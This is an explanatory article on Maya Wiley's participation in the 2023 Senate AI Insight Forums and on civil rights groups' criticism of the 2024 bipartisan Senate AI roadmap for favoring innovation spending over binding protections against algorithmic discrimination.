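# Maya Wiley at the Senate AI Insight Forums and the Leadership Conference's critique of the 2024 Senate AI roadmap

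## The first AI Insight Forum and Wiley's place in it

Maya Wiley is an American civil rights lawyer and the president of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition that presses Congress and federal agencies on civil rights. On September 13, 2023, she attended the first of nine closed meetings about artificial intelligence that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held for senators. Schumer called the meetings AI Insight Forums and hosted them with Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democrat Martin Heinrich. In May 2024 the four senators published a set of recommendations, the roadmap, and Wiley and other civil rights leaders objected that it put innovation ahead of protecting people from discriminatory AI.

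The Leadership Conference (2022) announced Wiley's appointment that March, and she took over on May 2. She had earlier been counsel to the mayor of New York City, the first Black woman in the job, and had chaired the city's Civilian Complaint Review Board, which handles complaints against the police. The coalition then had more than 230 member organizations, by its own count. She was still running it in 2026. The Leadership Conference (2026) issued a statement in her name as president on May 26, and LULAC, a Latino civil rights organization, listed her under the same title as a speaker at its convention that year.

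Six days before the forum, The Leadership Conference Education Fund, the coalition's research and education arm, launched the Center for Civil Rights and Technology. Wiley explained the launch by saying that AI, especially generative AI, had brought the civil rights struggle to an "inflection point", and that bad actors could use it for disinformation, deepfakes and discrimination. The Center was to push for AI laws that treat civil rights as a core issue, publish research, and bring civil rights groups together with academics and companies. Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, joined as Wiley's senior adviser. The launch announcement does not mention the forum, which Schumer had been planning since June, so the timing may have been deliberate or just convenient. The Center has lasted, and the coalition filed its *Civil Rights November Letter to Senate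 Commerce Committee Leadership* (2026), about a nomination to the Federal Communications Commission, under the Center's heading.

### How the meeting worked

Senate committees normally gather evidence at mostly public hearings, where senators question witnesses on the record. Schumer thought this too slow and too narrow for AI. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, quotes his view that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" would not be enough. The four hosts, who wrote the roadmap as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, also noted in it that AI does not fall within the jurisdiction of any single committee. They had already run three briefings for senators that summer, one classified, and wanted the forums to put experts who rarely talk to each other in one room. The Washington Times (2023) described the purpose more bluntly, as a way to bypass the open committee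 structure. The bypass was meant to be temporary, and Schumer told the guests that after listening, senators would "rely on our committees to lead the way", according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*.

The guests met the senators in the Kennedy Caucus Room of the Russell Senate Office Building, without press or public. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, that each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choosing, after which Schumer and Rounds led a discussion. The other senators could listen but not ask questions. The length of the meeting is uncertain. Jalonick and O'Brien called it "daylong", Miller implies it lasted about six hours, and Confino (2023) reported three hours in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to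 advise on AI policy*.

Schumer asked the guests for a show of hands. He later told reporters that the question was "is government needed to play a role in regulating AI", and that every hand went up (transcript in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*). Wiley confirmed this to CNN the next morning (CNN, 2023).

The question was easy to say yes to because it did not specify any rule or any agency to enforce one. The guests disagreed once they discussed either. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed the licensing that other companies favored. Wiley recalled that many of those who agreed with regulation were also asking senators not to copy the European Union. In the roadmap's summary of the day, the working group softened the result further, writing that everyone saw a role for government in "fostering AI innovation while establishing appropriate guardrails".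 Schumer had told reporters about support for innovation as a separate point, and mentioned that one person in the room had asked for $32 billion. The roadmap later included that figure as a spending target.

### Who was in the room

Accounts of the guest list differ, mainly over who counts as a guest. Miller counts 22 people and the Associated Press "almost two dozen", but the roadmap's appendix lists 31. Nine of the 31 are a second person from an organization already on the list, such as Nick Clegg of Meta, listed along with Mark Zuckerberg, and Laura MacCleery of the Latino civil rights organization UnidosUS, listed along with its president, Janet Murguía. Leaving out those nine gives 22, which probably explains the difference. The appendix does not distinguish speakers from people who accompanied them. Schumer said that more than 60 senators attended, and Miller says more than 65, or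 about two-thirds of the chamber.

Of the 22 seats, eleven went to technology companies, if Bill Gates is counted under Microsoft, his former company. A twelfth went to Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google. Miller puts the tech share slightly higher, at around 60 percent. Three seats went to unions: the AFL-CIO, the American Federation of Teachers and the Writers Guild. Two went to civil rights organizations, including Wiley's. The rest went to the film and aerospace trade associations, the Center for Humane Technology, the AI-testing organization Humane Intelligence, and one academic, Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, who studies algorithmic bias.

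Schumer called the forum balanced in his opening remarks. Raji told the Associated Press that the organizers had taken "a lot of care" to make the conversation as balanced as it could be, and that the real test was whose advice senators would follow. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, did not attend and was much more critical. She estimated the combined net worth of the room at $550 billion and doubted that such a group could represent the public. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University computer scientist who attended the fourth forum, told Miller that the first had been unbalanced and the later ones better. West and Stoyanovich have the stronger case on the seat count, since companies outnumbered civil rights groups by more than five to one. But speakers had equal time, so Wiley got the same three minutes as Elon Musk.

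People often quote Wiley's best-known comment on the forum's balance without its context. She told CNN that there was a "real power differential in the room" between those "focused on people" and "companies focused on competition". Just Security's *U.S. Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation* used the line to support its point that tech executives dominated the invitations. In the interview, though, Wiley was talking about what regulation is for. Her example was an exchange in which Musk, as she told it, dismissed concerns about the safety of self-driving cars and urged senators to worry about the end of civilization, and Raji answered that AI was already hurting people, including through self-driving cars. Wiley later used the phrase again about how well people in the room understood what AI means "for real people". Her complaint was about whose problems set the agenda,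 which is related to the guest list but distinct from it. She also began by praising the four hosts for holding the conversation at all.

### The argument over closed doors

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". He asked why the Senate would invite "all the biggest monopolists in the world" to give it advice and then shut the public out. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed a competing plan that would make companies get a license for high-risk AI systems from a new oversight body. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended but objected that the press could not watch and that senators had to sit in silence. She told Axios that the companies were getting "special treatment", according to Confino, and called closed sessions for tech giants a "terrible precedent" for making law.

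Schumer answered that the subject was unusually technical and that senators needed to learn it from experts. He compared the process to the one behind the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that put about $280 billion into areas including semiconductor manufacturing. The hosts also argued that privacy would make people more candid. Some senators found the day useful, including Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, who told reporters that she had expected a "nothingburger" but "learned a lot".

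The candor argument is hard to assess, because nobody outside can check what the guests said in private against what they say in public. Privacy also may not have been needed to get executives to come, since Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, attended the forum and testified at an open Senate hearing the same week. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* pointed out that lawmakers and federal agencies had already been working on AI rules for some time. The forum did bring two-thirds of the Senate into one room to hear about AI, which no single committee could have done.

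Wiley did not join the criticism of the format. When CNN's host asked whether the meeting should have been held in public, she said that the conversation was already public and would remain so, and credited Hawley and Blumenthal for that. She wanted more public conversation, and said that the coalition had created the Center partly to make that happen.

### What survives of the day

There is no public transcript of the forum. The record consists of the hosts' prepared statements, Schumer's remarks to reporters, what guests and senators told journalists, a few leaks, and one paragraph in the roadmap. That paragraph lists the workforce, national security, elections and health care as topics of discussion and mentions civil rights leaders among the guests, but it omits bias and discrimination, which mattered to Wiley. Schumer had brought up bias twice with reporters on the day of the forum.

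The roadmap's appendix links no written statements from the first forum, by Wiley or anyone else. For the second forum, in October 2023, it links statements for 20 of the 21 people it lists, and *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office, collects what participants submitted. The record of Wiley's contribution to the first forum therefore comes only from CNN, in her own account the next morning and in the host's introduction. According to the host, she told the group to make this a "fully democratic process" and to protect people "at the front end" instead of after the harm.

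### The legal terms behind the dispute

*Algorithmic discrimination* is unjustified worse treatment or outcomes for people in a protected group, such as a race or sex, that an automated system causes or contributes to. Some of it is deliberate, but much of it need not be. A hiring model that learns from a company's past decisions can reproduce an old pattern of discrimination without anyone intending it.

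Such cases fall under the legal theory of *disparate impact*, by which a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. The person suing does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate, which matters a great deal when the decision came from software. In employment, the theory rests on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

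Take an invented example. An employer uses a program to screen job applications. Of 100 applicants from group A, 60 pass. Of 100 from group B, 36 pass. The usual comparison divides the lower pass rate by the higher one:

0.36 ÷ 0.60 = 0.6

Federal guidelines from 1978 set a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The program's ratio is well below that. Group B would have needed 48 passes to reach 0.8, 12 more than it got.

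But the ratio alone does not prove that the employer broke the law. It does not show whether the employer intended to discriminate, and it is only the first step in a disparate impact case. The employer can answer that the screen is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that another method would have met the employer's needs with less harm and that the employer refused to adopt it. The ratio is also unreliable when there are few applicants. If 6 of 10 applicants passed in one group and 4 of 10 in the other, the ratio would be 0.67, which is below 0.8, but one more pass in the second group would raise it to 0.83. A ratio above 0.8 does not make a practice safe either, because a court can find a smaller gap significant when there are many applicants.

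The defense is harder to make if the program is a *black box system*, one whose decisions even its developers cannot readily explain. An employer who does not know why the program rejected 64 people from group B will struggle to show that the reasons were related to the job. The applicants may never learn that a program screened them, let alone how group A did. And a lawsuit of this kind starts only after the program has turned people away.

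## The civil rights arguments Wiley pressed

Wiley made five arguments about AI in September 2023, only some of which can be traced to the forum. CNN's host credited her with telling the group to prevent harm instead of repairing it, and Wiley said that her point about biased data was "part of what we were saying in the room". She made her remarks about the purpose of regulation and about Europe the next morning, in response to what other guests had said. She made her argument about elections two weeks later, in written testimony for a Senate hearing. Miller said the forum touched on deepfakes and elections, but Wiley did not tell CNN that she had raised them there.

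### What regulation is for

The show of hands for regulation left open a question Wiley asked on CNN: "what are we regulating for?" Different fears lead to different laws. Someone who fears that a future system will escape human control might want to require licenses for the largest models, but licensing would not help a tenant whom a scoring program rejects today.

Two news reports add detail to Wiley's example, the exchange between Elon Musk and Deborah Raji about self-driving cars. According to Edgerton (2023), in *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*, Musk wanted senators to focus on what he called "deeper AI" and described data centers big enough to see from space, with a level of intelligence that is hard to comprehend. Raji responded by citing Autopilot, the driving technology of Musk's company Tesla, which was under scrutiny after the deaths of some drivers. A person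 in the room told Kang, in *In show of force, Silicon Valley titans pledge getting this right*, that Musk did not respond. Both reporters relied on unnamed sources, but their accounts are consistent with the one Wiley gave on the record.

Wiley acknowledged Musk's fear, saying that "none of us want to live in Terminator world", but objected to his using it to dismiss a danger that already existed. On a September 15 podcast, she commented on Musk's grabbing "the headlines and sound bites" while ignoring the other ways AI affects people's lives, according to the episode summary, *Maya Wiley, President and CEO of the Leadership Conference* (Haddad, 2023). Musk could fairly answer that the end of civilization would outweigh everything else, even if it were unlikely. But Congress can regulate cars and superintelligence at the same time, and rules for cars are easier to write.

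### Models that learn from an unequal society

When CNN's host brought up face recognition, Wiley said tech firms would not dispute its problems, because there was so much research on them. She argued more broadly that developers build AI models on data "scraped from an unequal discriminatory society", and gave policing as an example. If police stop you, arrest you and take your biometrics, she said, "you show up in the data in a particular kind of way", even if they never charge you.

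She did not describe the next step. When police later search for an unknown suspect, the software compares the suspect's face with the faces on file and returns the closest matches, so it can only return people who are on file.

Suppose police hold photographs of 5,000 people from group A and 15,000 from group B, because officers stop group B more. Suppose also that each comparison has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match. An average search then produces 0.5 false matches from group A and 1.5 from group B. Group B gets three times as many false matches even though the software is equally accurate for both groups. If the software also errs twice as often on group B, that group's figure rises to 3, six times group A's. Better software would fix the difference in error rates but not the difference in the number of photographs held.

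Derrick Johnson, the president of the NAACP, gave a real example of the first problem at the October forum. In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation*, Johnson (2023) wrote that the FBI's fingerprint database includes people who were arrested and does not correct for dismissals or exonerations. Black men are overrepresented in the database, and because background checks draw on it, an arrest that led to no conviction can still appear when someone applies for a job.

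The best-known evidence on the second problem in 2023 was a 2019 evaluation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that tested 189 algorithms on more than 18 million photographs. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Several algorithms from Asian developers had no such gap between Asian and white faces. This suggests that training data matters, as Wiley said, though the agency did not study causes. Some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a database had no measurable gap.

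A more recent British test is closer to Wiley's example because it examined the software that police use to search their national database. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, measured how often the software wrongly proposed a match. Results released in December 2025 put the rate at a loose setting at 0.04 percent for white people, 4 percent for Asian people, 5.5 percent for Black people and 9.9 percent for Black women. The test covered one algorithm, a stricter setting produces fewer false matches, and a proposed match is not an arrest. Even so, a more than hundredfold gap between Black and white people in a system police already use strongly supports her argument.

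The evidence on hiring is more mixed. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five commercial and open models score about 361,000 invented résumés for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned names that signaled race and sex. The models scored Black men lower than white men with similar qualifications, and scored women higher than men. The differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. The study involved no employers, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. The result for women does not fit the simplest version of Wiley's argument, in which a model copies old discrimination, because past hiring discrimination mostly favored men. A weaker version still holds: a model trained on human data will not be neutral by default, and nobody can tell which way it is biased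 without testing it.

Lisa Rice, who runs the National Fair Housing Alliance, raised housing and credit at the fourth forum in November. Federal maps from the New Deal era marked communities of color as hazardous, and Rice argued that the inequality they helped create still shapes the data behind credit scores and tenant screening. Rice (2023) also wrote in *Written Statement of Ms. Lisa Rice* that discriminatory automated pricing costs Black and Latino mortgage borrowers $765 million a year. That overstates the research findings. The number comes from a 2019 draft by Robert Bartlett and colleagues that covered lenders of all kinds, including those with human loan officers. The 2022 published version lowered the estimate to about $450 million. It found that online lenders' racial price gaps were similar to other lenders' on mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller on federally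 insured ones.

Software sometimes discriminates less than people do, and the industry has emphasized this. Ondrej Linda of the property site Zillow told lawmakers that AI could be "more objective" if companies used it responsibly, according to MeriTalk's *Legislators Take Aim at AI-Fueled Bias in Housing*. Rice, who spoke alongside Linda, agreed that AI could help fight discrimination if its data were accurate and up to date.

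Janet Murguía of UnidosUS had rejected that standard of comparison at the first forum. In *Written Statement of Janet Murguía*, Murguía (2023) argued that a system should not pass because it is no more unfair than "our current reality". She also raised the problem of missing data, which Wiley did not mention on CNN. As many as 35 percent of Latino households lacked consistent internet access at home, so models trained on online data probably learn too little about Latinos.

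Much of the dispute is about which comparison to accept. If a lender's program halves an old disparity, the lender may be right that it has improved matters, and a borrower who still pays too much may also be right that the lender is breaking the law. At the fourth forum, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, told Miller that some products, such as software that analyzes videos of job candidates, may not work for anyone, and that an audit that only compares groups could miss this.

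Schumer accepted the basic claim, saying in *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks, Fourth AI Insight Forum* (2023) that unchecked bias in AI can do "very real harms", especially in marginalized communities.

### Preventing harm before release

Wiley had already called for prevention before the forum. In July 2023, after a roundtable with Vice President Kamala Harris, she said companies should be "identifying and preventing problems before they start", as quoted in Skadden Fellowships' *Maya Wiley Urges Vice President Harris to Protect against Discriminatory AI* (2023). Discrimination lawsuits come too late to prevent these problems, and Murguía added that companies often do not tell loan and job applicants that an AI screened them out.

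The most detailed proposal came from Damon Hewitt, president of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, at the fifth forum. In *Written Statement of Damon T. Hewitt* (2023), he wanted companies to assess AI for discrimination before and after deployment. He also wanted developers and the businesses that use their systems to owe the public a duty of care and to be liable for products that were not safe and effective. Johnson asked for regular audits with third-party verification.

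Opponents could fairly reply that discrimination is already illegal. In Axios' *Black, Latino leaders zero in on AI* (2023), Charlotte Burrows, then the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, said that September that people had started to think current laws did not apply to AI, but "Yes, they do." She was warning employers, whereas Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, used the same fact to question the need for new rules. Huddleston told Miller that existing regulations "did not disappear" when AI arrived. She was talking about elections, but the point also applies to hiring and lending. It rebuts the claim that AI operates outside the law but does not address Wiley's complaint about timing.

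Executives at that week's hearings said instead that companies like Microsoft could "fix things in hours and days". Just Security reports that Josh Hawley was unconvinced because this still meant correcting harm after the fact. A quick fix does nothing for applicants who have already been harmed. But testing before release also has limits, since a developer cannot foresee every way customers will use a product. That is a good reason to test again after release, as Hewitt proposed.

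Part of the industry supported prevention. Victoria Espinel, who heads the software trade group BSA, told senators that requiring companies to assess impacts and reduce risks was "essential". She wanted developers and the businesses that use their systems to have different duties, because each knows different things. Her proposal differs considerably from Hewitt's liability rule, but it implies that voluntary promises are not enough.

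### Europe, China and the cost of rules

Wiley called the European Union one of the "elephants in the room". She credited it with protecting consumers and privacy, requiring transparency, and guarding marginalized communities against risks such as face recognition. She told CNN that the United States could join the EU and "set the standard for the world". Many guests who had raised their hands for regulation did not want rules like the EU's. The EU's AI law was still a draft, so Wiley was recommending its general approach more than its specific wording.

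Companies argued that broad rules would burden developers and help foreign rivals. At a Senate hearing that week, a representative of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, warned that "overly broad and prescriptive regulation" could hand American leadership to competitors, including authoritarian countries. Microsoft's Brad Smith said that academics and entrepreneurs with a good idea should be able to release models "without huge barriers". In October, Linda Moore of TechNet, which represents technology executives, described a race in which China was "striving to win the AI battle". Schumer used similar language at the December forum on national security, referring to China, its government or its investors eight times in about 450 words, by Miller's count.

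The China argument is a serious objection to rules that would slow research on the most capable models. It is a much weaker objection to the rules Wiley cared about most, because China gains little if an American landlord has to check a tenant-screening program for bias.

The cost argument is better. A large company can pay for audits and lawyers more easily than a startup can. Wiley remarked that Europe was trying to protect startups, but that does not settle whether its rules would. CNN's host pointed out that companies had managed to comply with GDPR, Europe's privacy law, though at considerable expense. Their compliance shows that large firms can live with such rules, but it is weak evidence about whether the expense kept other firms from starting.

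### Disinformation aimed at voters of color

On September 27, Wiley made a different argument to the Senate Rules Committee, which oversees federal elections. She warned in *Testimony of Maya Wiley Before the U.S. Senate Committee on Rules* (2023) that AI could "turbocharge" the volume and spread of false claims about voting, and that communities of color were likely targets. The Senate Intelligence Committee had found that Russian operatives targeted African Americans more than any other group in 2016. In 2020, Latino and Asian communities in Chicago saw Facebook ads calling Joe Biden a communist. She also blamed platforms for cutting staff who might catch such material, and said YouTube had one person left in charge of misinformation policy worldwide.

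Wiley predicted that campaigns against voters of color would use AI fakes, but her examples showed the two only separately. The campaigns she cited against these voters did not depend on generative AI. She also cited AI fakes, such as a synthetic Donald Trump voice in an Iowa ad and a fabricated video of a Chicago mayoral candidate, but did not describe them as aimed at voters of color.

Hewitt made the prediction more concrete in November. Before the 2020 election, two men, Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl, sent 85,000 robocalls, largely to Black Americans. The calls falsely warned that voting by mail would expose people to police warrants, debt collectors and forced vaccination. A voice actor recorded the script for a few hundred dollars, and distributing the calls cost about $1,000. Hewitt argued that with AI, the next such scheme could clone a trusted voice and tailor its message in many languages.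 Part of this came true in January 2024, when a robocall imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats to skip their primary, though it targeted a party's voters and not a racial group.

Huddleston objected that such cases involve bad actors using the technology, and that the law already covers bad actors. Hewitt's own example partly supports her objection, since a federal court ruled that the 2020 robocalls violated the Voting Rights Act and the Ku Klux Klan Act. But that ruling came in March 2023, more than two years after the election, and the court's earlier order to stop the calls could not help voters who had already believed them.

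Wiley backed two bills. The REAL Political Advertisements Act would require a disclaimer on political ads that use AI-generated images or video. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates. Several senators worried that such bans could cover satire and parody, which the First Amendment protects. Huddleston thought something as harmless as automatic captions might trigger a labeling rule.

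Neither bill deals with discrimination in hiring or housing, and Wiley also asked for broader protections. She wanted safe systems developed with a range of affected people, continuous measures against algorithmic discrimination, privacy by default, notice when AI is in use, and the right to opt out and reach a human. The list closely follows the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House document. Alondra Nelson, who led its creation, was Wiley's adviser by the time Wiley made these requests.

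After the elections forum, Schumer also called the danger serious. In his summary, *Senator Schumer Closing Statement, Fifth AI Insight Forum* (2023), he added that AI could strengthen democratic institutions if Congress moved quickly on guardrails.

### Who gets a say

Murguía wanted the law to require developers to involve the communities their systems affect from the beginning, including in decisions about whether to build a system at all. Federal guidelines already encouraged developers to consult these communities, but she said that this was "just not happening". Her proposal would demand much more of companies than testing or an audit, because it would give outsiders some power over their products. She did not say who would choose the communities' representatives or what would happen if they disagreed.

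Other organizations made similar arguments in a joint letter of October 17, 2023, that called on Congress to regulate AI. In the text posted by Human Rights Watch (2023), one of the signatories, they say that the United States can lead in AI only through "responsible, rights-respecting innovation". They ask that future forums, hearings and bills draw on civil society and the communities that AI affects most. Their list of harms is wider than Wiley's and includes lost creative work and the energy and water that large language models consume. It is unclear whether the Leadership Conference signed, so the letter is better evidence of what the coalition's allies wanted than of its own position.

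The second forum met a week later. Access Now, a digital rights group that had also signed, complained that the guest list had venture capitalists and AI executives but "just a few civil society organizations". It counted three: the NAACP, the AFL-CIO Technology Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

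## What the roadmap said and why the coalition objected

On May 8, 2024, the Leadership Conference and four other organizations wrote to Schumer and Rounds about the AI bills they expected the senators to release. The other signers were the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, the consumer group Public Citizen, and Public Knowledge, which works on internet policy. Public Citizen's *Joint Letter to Sen. Schumer and Sen. Rounds on AI Guardrails* listed four things the "legislation package should include". The press release, Public Citizen's *Five Leading Consumer, Workers' Rights and Tech Groups Call for Comprehensive Guardrails*, said the package was due "in the coming days" and quoted K.J. Bagchi, a vice president of the Center, who called the four requests "basic protections".

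No package of bills came. A week later the four hosts published the roadmap, a list of recommendations to Senate committees.

| Request | What the five groups asked for | What the working group wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | "Clear and enforceable guidelines" on transparency, fairness and accountability | "We encourage the relevant committees to consider identifying any gaps" in how existing law applies |
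| Workers | "Robust safeguards" against harms such as job loss and deskilling, plus training and the right to bargain collectively over AI | "Encourages" efforts to ensure that unions, employers and others "are consulted", and legislation on training |
| Discrimination | Provisions that "prevent discriminatory practices in AI applications" | "Encourages committees to explore" how AI may affect groups differently, "both positively and negatively" |
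| Elections | Transparency measures and action against disinformation and deepfakes | "Encourages" committees and companies to "advance effective watermarking", and companies to "implement robust protections" |

The roadmap's verbs matter because encouraging a committee to consider something does not create a rule that an agency or a court can enforce. The committee can consider the idea, decide against it, and still have done all that the four senators asked.

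The letter was not very specific either. The five groups named no bill, agency or penalty, and did not say how a company should show that its system does not discriminate. Their most concrete request was for collective bargaining over AI, which the roadmap does not mention. But they did ask for binding law, while the senators left open whether most of the subjects the groups raised needed any new law.

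The groups may also have expected bills, which Schumer had not quite promised. He had told guests at the first forum that committees would lead on legislation. But at the fourth he spoke of working together on "the strongest legislation", so it was reasonable to hope for bills.

### The passage on discrimination

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group dealt with discrimination mainly in two paragraphs headed "High Impact Uses of AI". The senators wrote that existing laws, including civil rights laws, must cover AI "consistently and effectively", and must bind those who build, deploy or use it. They also wrote that where the law requires a clear understanding of how a system works, the opacity of some black box systems "may be unacceptable". On this view, a company could not excuse itself by saying that the software made the decision. Neither statement by the senators creates a new duty, and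 the second helps only where a law already requires such an understanding.

The senators then turned to gaps in the law. Suppose someone wanted a rule requiring employers to test hiring programs, like the hypothetical one described earlier, before using them. Under the roadmap, a committee would first have to consider looking for gaps, and then find one. It would then have to decide that new language was "needed" and that requirements on hiring software were "necessary", and work out those requirements "case-by-case". The committee could stop at any of these steps and still be following the roadmap.

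The roadmap is firmer in one part, which says any new language "should ensure" that regulators can get information "directly relevant to enforcing existing law". This would help with a problem Janet Murguía had raised, that job and loan applicants often do not know a program turned them down. A regulator with access to the program's results could find a disparity that no single applicant could see.

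Civil rights groups were most annoyed by the sentence in which the senators acknowledged that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact", including "unintended harmful bias". The senators did not say whether they shared the concerns or whether the harm had ever happened.

Schumer had been much more direct. In his closing remarks at the fourth forum in 2023, he called the harms of unchecked bias real and said the federal government "must be involved in creating guardrails to mitigate bias", though he also said AI could empower communities if done right. On the day the roadmap came out, he told the Senate that many big AI systems "have bias built into them" (*Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*). So the weak wording probably reflects what all four senators could sign more than what Schumer believed. Young said of the document in general: "Where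 vagueness was required to come to an agreement, we embrace vagueness" (*Senators unveil plan for AI regulation, as companies race ahead*, a Washington Post report reposted by Digital Arizona News).

The working group had heard the stronger case at its fourth forum. According to its appendix, a number of participants testified there that the effects of AI in areas such as housing and criminal justice were "not hypothetical" and were "happening now". Some suggested testing high-impact systems for civil rights effects before deployment, which is close to what Wiley and Damon Hewitt wanted, but the senators did not recommend it. In the roadmap, they encouraged companies not to release systems that fail "industry standards", and asked committees for a framework specifying when the law should require evaluation before release.

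The roadmap's recommendations for particular industries were uneven. In finance, it encouraged committees to develop legislation ensuring that firms use "accurate and representative data" in their models and that regulators have the tools to enforce the law. This proposal, though brief, bears directly on biased lending. In housing, it recommended only that committees "investigate the opportunities and risks" while "recognizing the utility of existing laws". It made no recommendation about AI in policing or criminal trials. Its one proposal on law enforcement was to expand the use of data analytics against drug trafficking.

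### The $32 billion

The working group was much more specific about money, setting a goal of at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defense, to be reached "as soon as possible". Roll Call's *Schumer proposes $32 billion annual spending under AI road map* (2024) reports that the figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt led and which issued its final report in 2021. The commission had proposed doubling spending each year, from $8 billion in fiscal 2024 to $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion from 2026. Schumer expected that Congress would have to spend about the same amount on AI for defense.

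Here too, the senators formally did no more than encourage the Appropriations Committee and the executive branch to "continue assessing" how to meet the need. But they also gave an amount, suggested emergency funding to reach it, and listed the agencies, accounts and bills they had in mind.

The roadmap called for enough money and staff for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, to act promptly. It asked for nothing similar for the agencies that enforce civil rights law, although it relied mainly on existing civil rights law to address biased AI. The "trustworthy AI" topics it proposed for research included transparency, explainability, privacy, interoperability and security, but not fairness.

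### Wiley's two responses

Wiley's first response was mixed. In *AI Roadmap Reflects a Step Toward Bipartisanship*, which the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights issued on May 15, she called the roadmap "a first small step" and welcomed the agreement between the parties. She approved of its support for limiting the personal data companies collect, which she connected to the American Privacy Rights Act, a proposed federal privacy law. She also credited the senators with recognizing that workers deserve a say in AI policy.

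Her main objection was that the "focus on promoting innovation and industry overshadows the real-world harms". She wanted "preventive guardrails", as she had in 2023, and listed elections, health care, housing, education and the criminal legal system as areas where technology could help or harm people. She said the roadmap did not go far enough on elections, but praised three bills the Senate Rules Committee was considering that day. Schumer supported them too, so the coalition was getting some of what it wanted on elections outside the roadmap.

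She was harsher on May 21, in emailed comments for Roll Call's *Senate AI 'road map' potentially a dangerous detour, critics say*. She said the senators had "missed an opportunity to present real ideas" and that the framework "focuses almost solely on the type of investment needed to bolster Big Tech". She contrasted this with "known harms that occur every day", such as black box systems that deny people housing, jobs and education.

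Taken literally, "almost solely" is wrong. The section on supporting innovation, which contains most of the spending proposals, takes up a little over four of the sixteen pages of recommendations (pages 5 to 20). The other pages cover national security, workers, high-impact uses, elections, privacy, liability, transparency and the risks of advanced AI. The working group supported "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" and encouraged committees to consider banning AI for social scoring, meaning systems that rate citizens on their behavior. Wiley had praised the parts on privacy and workers six days earlier.

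Much of the money would go to federal agencies, national laboratories and academic research, and some of the proposals were for small businesses, so "Big Tech" is also too simple a description of the recipients. Large companies could still benefit indirectly, for example if researchers spent their grants on renting computing power from them. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who led the AI Now Institute, warned that the spending could strengthen the companies that provide AI infrastructure. They wanted assurances against this, but the roadmap does not include any.

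Wiley's complaint is fairer when applied to which subjects the roadmap covers in detail. The roadmap names the semiconductor programs the senators wanted to fund but doesn't specify what a landlord should do before using a tenant-screening program. Her first statement, that innovation overshadows harm, fits the text better than her second.

### What her allies added

Several of the critics had ties to Wiley. A month before the roadmap, the Center named an advisory council that included Hewitt, Murguía, Lisa Rice and Alondra Nelson, as Axios' *Civil rights group taps AI advisory council* (2024) reported. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Center for Civil Rights and Technology Advisory Council* also lists the law professor Spencer Overton and the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian as members, and Rice as a member of the coalition's board. These critics spoke for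 themselves or their own organizations, but their agreement with Wiley is not entirely independent evidence.

Nelson, who was also Wiley's senior adviser, credited the senators with seeking bipartisan agreement early, in a statement collected in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024). But she said that the roadmap "starts where many attempts at landmark legislation end", already "whittled down by compromise". Committees would have to compromise again to pass anything, so a weak starting point could lead to an even weaker law. A committee with more agreement among its members could instead go further than the four hosts did.

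Hewitt compared the roadmap to a treadmill, with "lots of energy expended, but little forward movement". His alternative was the Online Civil Rights Act, a model bill that the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law had released in December 2023 and that twenty other organizations had endorsed. The committee's *Legislation Needed Now to Prevent Discrimination and Other Harms* promotes the bill, which would ban algorithmic discrimination, require testing for bias before and after deployment, and give people a right to an explanation of how AI affects them. Senators therefore could not easily claim that they had no legislative text to work from. But Hewitt went too far in calling the roadmap "completely devoid of substantive recommendations or legislative steps" on civil rights, because its proposal on financial data is both a substantive recommendation and a legislative step.

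Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union said that tenant-screening systems can attach criminal or eviction records to the wrong person because the names are similar, and that these errors affect Black and Latino people most. He wanted the law to require audits and to make companies shut down any system whose discrimination they cannot fix. He was also one of the few to connect civil rights with the military and intelligence proposals. He said the senators supported more money for national security AI but proposed almost no mandatory safeguards on surveillance, watchlists, border searches or lethal force.

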